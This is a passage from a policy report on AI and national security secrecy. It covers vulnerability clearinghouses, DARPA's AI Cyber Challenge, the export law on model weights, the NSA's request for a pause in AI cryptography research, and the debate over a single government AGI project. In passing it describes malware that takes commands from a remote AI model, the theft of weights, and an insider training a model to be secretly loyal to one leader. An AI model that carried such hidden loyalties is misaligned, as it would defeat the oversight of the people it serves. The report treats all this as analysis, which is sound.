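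If the arrangements work as intended, the clearinghouse will hold a list of serious flaws that nobody has fixed yet, confirmed and ranked by importance. An intruder who copied the list could skip most of the work of finding a way into vulnerable systems. Each entry becomes much less useful to an intruder once people install the patch, so the clearinghouse can limit the danger by moving quickly and deleting details it no longer needs. AI companies hold similar secrets, including the cryptographic weaknesses that, as The New York Times reported in December 2026, led the NSA to ask two of them to pause research.

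The benchmarks are sensitive for other reasons. A leak would expose any real unpatched flaws they include, and a rival could use stolen tests to measure and improve its own models. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold. The risk from early access depends on whether officials query the model on the developer's servers or hold a copy of the weights. The order requires protection against insiders and hackers but does not specify which form of access to use.

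The order also doesn't mention the VEP. The NSA will help run the clearinghouse while continuing to use flaws for spying. The order doesn't require the agency to disclose everything the clearinghouse finds, or forbid it to exploit a flaw before the patch is ready. Companies may hesitate to report flaws as a result. A public promise to send every flaw submitted to the clearinghouse to the software's maker would remove much of the doubt, but it would also mean losing some intelligence.

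### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, had already tried a more open approach. In August 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The health research agency ARPA-H joined as a partner, and AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provided technical support. Seven teams reached the final, and each received $2 million to continue.

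For the final, the organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team's system had to find a flaw, prove it by producing an input that triggered it, and write a patch that fixed the problem without breaking the program. The scoring rewarded repairs more than discoveries and penalised slow or inaccurate work.

DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group led by Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

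These results show that automated repair was practical by 2025, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the cost per task excludes two years of development. The tests covered C and Java programs, so they are weaker evidence about other software.

The finalists had to publish their systems as open source. DARPA reasoned that hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers needed the tools most and could least afford them. It set aside another $1.4 million to help the teams adapt their systems to software used in critical infrastructure.

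The policy of releasing these systems has a real drawback, because attackers can download them and use the part that finds flaws. But defenders can run the systems on a program before releasing it, when attackers don't yet have it to search. The contest also gave most of its rewards for repairing flaws, which attackers don't need to do. By late 2026, stronger commercial models are on sale, so withholding the 2025 systems would deny attackers little.

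DARPA didn't make everything public at once. The teams reported the 18 real flaws privately to the maintainers, who could fix them before others learned the details. A government can therefore publish a tool for finding flaws while keeping each flaw secret until it is fixed.

### How far the record carries over to AI models

Hacking tools are usually small. One module in the Chinese criminals' version of Coruna was 257 kilobytes, which would take 21 seconds to send at 100 kilobits per second. A one-terabyte AI model would take two and a half years at the same speed. Large size doesn't fully protect a model, however, because the upper estimate for the CIA's loss is 34 terabytes, which is larger than the weights of any well-known model.

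Running a stolen model also costs more than using a stolen exploit. The people behind WannaCry needed no special hardware, because their victims' computers spread the software. A large model needs expensive chips, so it would probably spread more slowly from states to criminals than EternalBlue did, unless someone distilled it or sold access to it. Coruna's path suggests that people would sell such access if it were profitable.

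Using an AI model doesn't usually expose it the way using an exploit does. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that got its commands from an AI model on a remote server. The team linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Investigators who captured it could read the prompts it sent, but the model's weights were never on the victim's machine. A state could use a secret model this way for years and lose only the exploits the model produced. Putting a small model inside the malware so that it could work offline would be riskier, because the target might then capture the weights too. AI may also make captured exploits more useful, since it can help a target work out how they operate and adapt them.

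The biggest difference between a leaked exploit and a stolen AI model is patching. Microsoft's update made EternalBlue useless against every machine that installed it, but no update can disable a stolen model. If the model is dangerous because it finds software flaws, defenders can run a similar model and repair many of those flaws first, which gives them some of the benefit of a patch. A model that is dangerous because it can simulate a weapon may leave defenders with nothing to repair.

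The human failures apply more directly to AI projects. Schulte and Williams both worked on the tools they stole, and a government AI project has to trust its engineers similarly. The CIA doubted that it would have noticed a silent theft, and the same doubt applies equally to model weights. But nobody can calculate the rate of such losses from the public record, because agencies don't reveal how many tools they have built, used and kept secret.

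## What the law can keep secret

Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams went to prison for taking tools that the CIA and a defence contractor had kept secret. American law gives the government much less power over AI knowledge that a company or university produces with its own money, and almost none over published knowledge. The government relies mainly on classification, export control, the Atomic Energy Act and secrecy orders on patents.

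### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. The official must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do, and the subject must be on a list that includes science and technology relating to national security.

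If an engineer at Los Alamos finds a better way to train models on weapons simulations, the Department of Energy can classify the method at once. The order gives the department no power over the same method if an engineer at a start-up finds it with private money, however dangerous it is. An agency can sometimes get around this limit by hiring the start-up, because the order covers work contractors do for the government.

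The order also lets officials classify a compilation, meaning a set of harmless items that together reveal something sensitive. This could apply to a model trained on simulation logs that are each safe to publish. But officials may not classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. They must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it.

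### Nuclear information, secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which kept a rule from 1946, treats information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. The category also covers the production of plutonium and enriched uranium. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The definition makes no exception for private work.

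As written, the act could therefore apply to a private AI model that worked out an unpublished weapon design from public physics papers. The closest court test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication in March. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

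Nobody knows whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress a bomb design that a private person derives independently. It is also unclear whether a model's weights would count as Restricted Data if the model could produce such a design but nobody had asked it to.

Congress made nuclear weapon design secret from its creation but has passed no similar law for AI or biology. The nuclear rule is tolerable because weapon design is a narrow subject with few civilian uses. The same rule for AI training methods would cover the daily work of thousands of companies and universities.

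### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can apply to private inventions, but only those submitted to the patent office. If a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who breaks it can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison, but one who obeys can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

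In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device. He and the university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

AI developers can easily avoid patent secrecy orders. Inventors must explain how their inventions work to get a patent, so a company that wants to protect a training method often keeps it as a trade secret instead of applying. Researchers who want everyone to use a method can post a paper. American law still gives them a year after publication to apply for a patent, but by then a secrecy order would be pointless.

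### Export control and foreign nationals

Export controls cover more AI work because they apply to knowledge as well as goods, and to private companies. The Commerce Department controls dual-use technology, and the State Department controls military technology. Under Commerce's "deemed export" rule, according to Lawfare, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Chinese engineer in Texas reads a controlled chip design, the employer has exported it to China. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

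The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Anthropic received one on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

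Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Someone who prompts a model receives an answer but no weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as an open question whether the provider has exported anything. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that if this does count as an export, then, strangely, an export could take place even when the model and the user are both in the United States. The letter was withdrawn before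 any court could settle the matter.

A model's answers may also be controlled. If a model explains how to make a controlled missile part, the explanation could be controlled technical data, even though nobody wrote it down beforehand. Just Security argues that existing law clearly covers such answers, but that neither department has issued authoritative guidance. The rules assume that an exporter knows what it is sending and to whom, but a company answering millions of prompts often doesn't.

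### Fundamental research and published information

The largest exemption from these controls dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson reported in 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired much American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of the damage.

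President Reagan largely accepted this in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Such results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency thinks research it funds needs protection, it should classify the work, preferably before making the award. It may restrict unclassified fundamental research only as a statute allows. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001.

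NSDD-189 is presidential policy, so a president could withdraw it without Congress. The Commerce Department's export rules give it firmer legal effect. They exclude technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. A separate exclusion covers anything already published, meaning available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further.

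The exclusions cover research results, but not everything that goes into the work. A company's controlled design stays controlled when a professor uses it in an open project. Researchers also lose the fundamental-research exclusion if they accept limits on publication for national security or commercial reasons, so many universities refuse contracts that let a sponsor veto publication. A sponsor may still check a paper for its own confidential information before publication.

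### Where this leaves open weights

For a short time, American export rules explicitly covered model weights. In January 2025, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible, issued the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, so it covered no open-weight model of any size, an omission that *The Open Weight Paradox* criticizes.

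The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. That August, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the administration also opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the diffusion rule and removed its control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

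As of December 2026, a developer can therefore publish the weights of an ordinary unclassified model without an export licence, and anyone may then pass them on to China or elsewhere. But weights that only approved researchers can download, or that come with a ban on sharing them, may not count as published. A developer that adds such terms to reduce misuse could make its model subject to export rules that don't apply to a completely open one.

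No export control applies specifically to unpublished weights any more, but the general export rules still cover them. A company may still need a licence to send them to a blacklisted firm or to help a foreign weapons programme, and Commerce can send another letter. Nobody has tested whether such a letter could stop a developer from publishing weights. A court might treat that as prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, which American judges rarely allow.

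The new controls are mostly on hardware. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Khawam considers export controls useful only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a more promising place to apply them than published weights, which anyone can download. But a Chinese laboratory can run an American open-weight model on hardware it already has.

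### A university model from grant to release

Suppose a team at an American university wins a federal grant to train a model that predicts how alloys behave at high temperatures. One member is a doctoral student from China. The team plans to train the model on published measurements and release the weights.

The first legal question is whether the terms of the grant make the work fundamental research. It counts as fundamental research if the team is free to publish and to choose its students. If the university agrees to let an official block publication, or to allow only Americans to take part, it gives up most of the protection that status provides. The funder's research-security checks apply in either case.

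During training, the student can write code, read the training data and handle the weights without an export licence. The data are already public, and the code and weights are results that the team intends to publish. If the university applies to patent the training method, the government can review the application and, in principle, order secrecy. The weights count as published once the team posts them without restrictions.

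Now suppose that, before release, the team discovers that the model is very good at designing coatings for jet engine turbine blades. Export rules already control some technology for making these blades. The researchers decide that publishing would be irresponsible and keep the weights private. The exclusion then no longer applies, because it covers only results that researchers intend to publish. If the weights count as controlled technology, the university may need a licence to let the student keep using a model they helped build. It would have needed no licence if the team had published the model without testing it. The export rules therefore give universities a reason not to examine their models' capabilities too closely.

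The position changes again if the team adds restricted data.

| Training data | Can the Chinese student take part? | Can the team publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Published measurements | Yes | Yes |
| An engine maker's export-controlled data | Only with a licence | Unclear, so the team would need advice from Commerce |
| Controlled unclassified information from an agency | Only if the agency's terms and export law allow it | Only with the agency's approval |
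| Secret data or Restricted Data | No | No, unless the government declassifies them |

The engine maker's data cause the most difficulty. Commerce would require a licence to give the student access to the files, and it would probably refuse one for a Chinese citizen. The law is much less clear about the finished model. If the model can reproduce the engine maker's measurements, releasing it would release controlled technology. If it has only learned general patterns from them, the team could argue that the weights reveal nothing controlled. No published rule specifies how much a model must reveal before export law treats its weights like its training data.

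The same team in Munich or Manchester would face somewhat different rules. EU dual-use law mainly controls technology when it leaves the EU and has no general counterpart to the American deemed-export rule. The student could therefore usually read the engine maker's files in Germany, but sending them to China would require a licence. Britain also has no general deemed-export rule, but it requires students and researchers from many countries, including China, to get a certificate before they work on sensitive subjects. Both the EU and Britain exempt information in the public domain, which should cover freely published weights. Their exemption for unpublished research covers only basic science, whereas America's NSDD-189 also includes applied research.

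### The congressional findings of 2025

Some members of Congress believe the fundamental-research exemption is too generous. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese co-authors or partners. The committee linked them to more than $2.5 billion in funding, and more than half of the papers involved organisations with ties to China's defence research and industry. In one project, researchers from Arizona State University and the University of Texas worked with two Chinese universities on decision-making under uncertainty, which the committee considered useful for electronic warfare.

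A second report, in December 2025, covered the Department of Energy. The committee's investigators found that scientists funded by the department had worked with Chinese researchers on more than 4,300 papers from the same two years. About half of the papers involved institutions with ties to China's military or defence industry.

The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, proposed denying federal science funding to researchers who work with institutions controlled by foreign adversaries. The House included the proposal in its defence bill for 2026, but Congress left it out of the final law.

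Universities replied that broad bans would do the country more harm than good. In an October 2025 letter, more than 750 academics and senior university staff asked Congress for narrowly targeted measures. They warned that the United States was competing for scientists and could drive them away. American scientists also learn from their Chinese partners, whose country now leads in some fields.

The committee's numbers show how common such collaboration is, but they don't measure how much capability it gave China. Anyone could read the published papers, and the $2.5 billion is the value of the associated grants, not of anything China received. But co-authors also share methods, unpublished results and experience of what failed, which a count of papers doesn't include. The committee's case is strongest where the partner is a military laboratory and the subject has an obvious military use.

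The universities have some evidence that strict enforcement can slow research. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied American life scientists after NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018. They reported in 2024 that scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners in other countries. The study couldn't put a value on any secrets the investigations protected, so neither side has shown whether slower research or lost secrets would do more harm. A targeted rule, such as a ban on joint work with named military laboratories, would avoid most of the harm universities fear.

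### Cryptography from the 1970s to 2000

Cryptography, the science of codes, shows what can happen when a government tries to control research it no longer dominates. In the 1970s Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). Until then, cryptography had largely been a government field, and the NSA had faced little outside competition.

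In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to an engineering society as a private member. He warned that its planned sessions on cryptography could violate weapons export rules because foreigners would hear them. Stanford's lawyers thought students would be more vulnerable than a professor, so Professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the rules to license academic speech about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

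The agency also sought a larger role in funding such research. Its director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that unrestricted publication could damage national security. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did, but the system had no legal force and gradually lost importance.

By the 1990s the dispute had moved from papers to software. The government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and spent three years investigating Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free program PGP, after the program spread abroad. The investigation ended in 1996 without charges. In another case, officials allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but not of a disk with the same code, and a federal judge in Washington upheld the decision.

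Other courts sided with researchers. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled for him in May 1999, holding that source code could be speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before a new ruling. In a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

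Developers of open-weight models may rely on these cases, but both courts considered it important that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Nobody can read a trillion weights in that way. A judge might accept that a paper about a training method is speech and still treat the weights mainly as a working machine.

### The request to OpenAI and Anthropic

The old dispute returned, this time over codes that AI might break, when The New York Times reported on 3 December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it.

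*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private discussions to the summer. The two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told officials they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

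On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the official post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

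The statement did not mention a request to pause, but it argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies were continuing their tests.

The NSA may have asked the companies because it had little power to order them. They appear to have made the discoveries in their own research, so Executive Order 13526 would not let officials classify those results, although the NSA could classify its own analysis of them. The subject isn't nuclear, and neither company has announced a patent application. Commerce could send another "is informed" letter to keep the findings from foreign employees and customers, but the letter would not require American staff to stop work. An attempt to prevent publication would probably revive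 the arguments in Bernstein's case.

The government also has influence as a large customer and a regulator. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. No published rule appears to give the administration that power, and Executive Order 14409 bars its own testing arrangements from becoming a mandatory licence. If companies comply because they fear losing contracts or receiving another letter like the one in June, outsiders can't easily find out what officials demanded or challenge it in court.

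Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, published the best-known argument against a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time, but distinguishes it from slowing research. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed. Goldwasser also thinks no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

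Anthropic had already been handling its discoveries according to how dangerous they were. In July 2026 it published new attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. The findings Anthropic withheld in December do concern cryptography in use.

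Goldwasser's distinction works well for publication, but it doesn't fully answer the fear of theft. Once researchers have found a weakness, a spy can steal it from their computers even if they never publish it. A smaller team would give the spy fewer people and machines to attack, but it would also leave fewer experts to check whether the weakness is real and whether the replacement codes have one too.

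How long secrecy helps depends on how fast people replace the vulnerable codes. Commey's model of AI releases allows a rough estimate. If an organisation takes 1/μ years on average to replace its codes, and adversaries take 1/λ years on average to find or steal the weakness, the organisation has a μ / (μ + λ) chance of finishing first. Commey's illustrative λ of 0.95 means adversaries need just over a year on average. A company that needs six months on average then has a 68% chance of finishing in time, while a hospital network that needs five years has a 17% chance. If adversaries needed ten years on average, the chances would rise to 95% and 67%.

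Even an organisation that finishes first can't protect messages an adversary has already recorded. Someone who stored its encrypted traffic in 2026 could still read it after learning how to break the encryption.

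## Whether to put advanced AI in one secret government project

Some people want the most advanced American AI developed in one tightly guarded project that the government runs or directs. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at every mental task, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. If the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who found the cryptographic weaknesses had been working in such a project, officials could have classified their results at once.

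### How the idea reached Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. One of them, *The Project*, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their work more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. This was mainly a forecast, but Aschenbrenner also argued that start-ups couldn't protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

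Some readers worried that the forecast would help bring about what it predicted. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online essay from the same year, objected that he made a dangerous race more likely by putting national security ahead of everything else, and that he gave too little thought to a pause.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. The commission mostly wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, with priority for their supplies, and did not describe a secret laboratory. Gibbons notes that the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, used the same comparison in February 2025, when he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

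The most detailed plan came two months later from Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is based on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers and AI researchers. Harris and Harris concluded that a national project would need new data centres, because teams studying upgrades to existing ones had provisionally found that they couldn't be upgraded. The Department of Energy could supervise, but most of the experts they asked, including some officials, doubted that the government could run such fast-moving work day to day. Private investors would pay for the AI itself, and the state for security and oversight. Many of the sources are anonymous and long passages are redacted, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

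### Official policy in late 2026

The US government has not adopted the idea of a single secret project. Its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, ties American leadership to having the "largest AI ecosystem". In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign interference. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* reports that the Attorney General said "American innovators" would continue to develop the technology. The Genesis Mission also relies on competing companies. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that a group including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Amazon committed more than $2.4 billion to the mission in October.

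President Trump is unlikely to merge the AI companies into one project soon, because he has already given way to objections to a mild control. He was due to sign an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called him to argue that that version's 90-day review of new models would slow American companies down.

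Part-ownership has more political support. Trump is open to it, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Ackerman argues for nationalisation because he sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not own. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both control and ownership, and notes that calls for central management follow every major technological revolution. A public stake would not by itself create a single secret project, since the state could own half of each of three rival companies without changing their security.

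A later president might be able to centralise advanced AI development without nationalising anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the supply of essential goods. If the government took most of the advanced chips for its own project, it could in effect stop private companies from training leading models. It is disputed whether the government could use the act this way without approval from Congress or the courts.

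### The case for better security

If three companies are developing advanced AI, a thief needs to find only one weak point among all their servers, administrators and suppliers. Merging the companies should leave fewer systems to defend and perhaps fewer models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that is sceptical of a single project overall, accepts that this would improve security if nothing else changed. But the number of employees and buildings depends on the size of the work, not on how many organisations share it. If the merged project grew larger than the three companies combined, spies would have more people to recruit and more buildings to break into.

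The second premise is that only a state can resist another state's spies. A government can supply armed guards, intelligence about foreign hackers and the threat of prison. A companion essay by Aschenbrenner, *Lock Down the Labs*, cites an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing AGI weights its top priority, it would probably succeed even after a crash effort by the companies. The expert thought only something close to a government project could get the risk of theft below 10%.

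That is one person's guess from 2024, made before RAND concluded that sites able to run finished models at SL5 were feasible. The government's security record is also mixed. According to Aschenbrenner, foreign spies stole 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The NSA and CIA have also both lost hacking tools.

Forethought replies that the state could give the same help to several companies. It could also set very high security standards and make the companies pay to meet them, which they might well do to stay in such a profitable business. The need for state help is therefore a stronger argument for government involvement in security than for a merger.

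Supporters also expect stricter vetting to give a government project more trustworthy staff, but the vetting would shut out some of the best researchers. A senior researcher at one leading company told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. Harris and Harris propose expanding a scheme that gives foreign staff at national laboratories limited access to classified work. Isolation would put off others. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. If the government had absorbed every leading company, these engineers might find no comparable American start-up, but they could still go abroad or leave the field.

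A merger would also give rivals a more valuable target than any single company, because one project would hold the best American AI. Rivals would probably attack it harder, and perhaps before its defences were ready. Forethought therefore thinks a single project would be better at keeping AI from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, than from China, which has the most skill and would gain the most.

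Sabotage is a danger as well as theft. Harris and Harris describe an attack costing less than $30,000 that could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months, though they say the fix is fairly cheap. If a single project lost its only secure site, its managers would have to stop work or move it somewhere less secure. If there were several projects, the others could continue.

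### One project and three, in numbers

Whether a single project is safer from theft than several companies depends on how its risk compares with the chance that at least one company loses a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a 10% chance of having their best model stolen over some period, and that the risks are independent. The chance that no model is stolen is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project is safer if its own risk is below 27%, which includes a risk of 25%, two and a half times that of each company.

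The risks are unlikely to be independent, though, because the companies buy similar chips and use much of the same software. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw exposes all three, and the rest of each company's 10% risk is its own. The chance of at least one theft falls to 19%. If the shared flaw accounts for all of the risk, either all three companies are robbed or none is, and the chance is 10%, so a single project with the same flaw would be no safer.

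A stronger attacker matters just as much. Suppose the single project's defences halve the risk per serious attempt to 5%, and that the three companies would have faced one attempt each.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Three companies, independent risks of 10% | 27% |
| Three companies, about half of each risk shared | 19% |
| Three companies, all of each risk shared | 10% |
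| Three companies, independent risks halved with state help | 14% |
| One project, one attempt at 5% | 5% |
| One project, six attempts at 5% | 26% |
| One project, seven attempts at 5% | 30% |

The single project loses its advantage over companies without state help at the seventh attempt, so rivals would have to make more than twice as many attempts in total as they would make against the three companies. It seems plausible that they would if they believed the project would decide who dominated the world. Compared with companies that have state help, the single project would fall behind at the fourth attempt, when its risk reaches 19%.

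Counting any theft as equally bad also favours the single project. A thief can steal from any of the companies if their models are about equally good, but if one company is far ahead, the theft that matters most is from that company, and the chance of that is only 10%. A thief who gets into the single project may also find the pooled methods of all three companies.

### What the Manhattan Project lost

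The Manhattan Project is the best-documented test of secrecy on this scale. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to Tschirhart and Stockton, and its managers divided the work so that most workers knew only their own part. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, scientists lived on a fenced site under surveillance. They could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles.

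These measures appear to have kept the bomb's design from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who approached the Soviets at 19, separately gave them information about the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rough sketches of parts. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent, worked at the project's sites in Oak Ridge and Dayton. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one.

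Compartments limited what Greenglass could reveal, because he knew little beyond his own workshop. They limited Fuchs much less, because he worked on the theory of the bomb and had to understand how its parts fitted together. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also insisted that scientists be free to discuss problems across groups, because restricting them would have slowed the work. The leaders of an AI project would face the same choice between secrecy and speed, and however strictly they divided the work, a few people would still need to understand the whole system.

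Vetting failed too. The British security service had received a report that Fuchs was a communist and cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on that clearance. Both Fuchs and Hall acted mainly from conviction, so checks on their finances would have revealed little.

Even with its spies' help, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb without espionage by 1951 or 1952, so the spies probably saved it two or three years. A state that already had the chips could use stolen AI weights much sooner.

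Three separate bomb projects might not have kept their secrets any better, but supporters of a single AI project can't assume that isolation, vetting and compartmentalization will stop a capable state from recruiting the few people who matter most.

### Power and outside scrutiny

Forethought tentatively opposes a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. While several companies compete, experts at one can expose false claims or dangerous practices at another, and have a commercial reason to do so. Under a single project, few people outside would have the skill or access to check its work. Someone inside might train a model to be secretly loyal to one leader, with less risk of being noticed. Forethought thinks this would make a coup more likely.

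A single secret project would probably also leave everyone outside it with worse AI. Companies sell their best models because customers would otherwise go to a rival, but a state monopoly would have no rivals. Scientists, businesses and local governments might have to use much weaker systems than the national government. The project could license companies to adapt and sell its models, which would restore some competition, but it could withdraw the licences at any time.

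Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to flourish once the most dangerous period has passed, and compares this to Boeing using its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He also considers private control of advanced AI more dangerous than government control. He argues that American courts, laws and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested.

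The comparison is fair, but the American system has its own weakness. Gibbons notes that the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and sees a similar danger in letting the heads of AI companies decide what to release. Moving AI into a government project would not remove that danger if one official could then run the project alone.

Harris and Harris share this concern, although they want the country to prepare for a national project. They point out that tight security requires putting a small group in charge, which makes abuse easier to commit and harder to detect. They would require several people to approve major decisions, and would have overseers talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers' reports.

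### How rivals might respond

A single project could not be kept secret as Los Alamos was. According to everyone who advised Harris and Harris, its electricity use would reveal it. Spreading the computers across several states would not solve the problem, because the links between the sites would be vulnerable to attack. China would know about the project from the start, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

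Pooling all the chips might still give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow development and test a dangerous system properly. Forethought considers this possible but far from certain. China might merge its own companies, perhaps more efficiently, and American bureaucracy might cancel out some of the gain. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically harder to stop at the critical moment.

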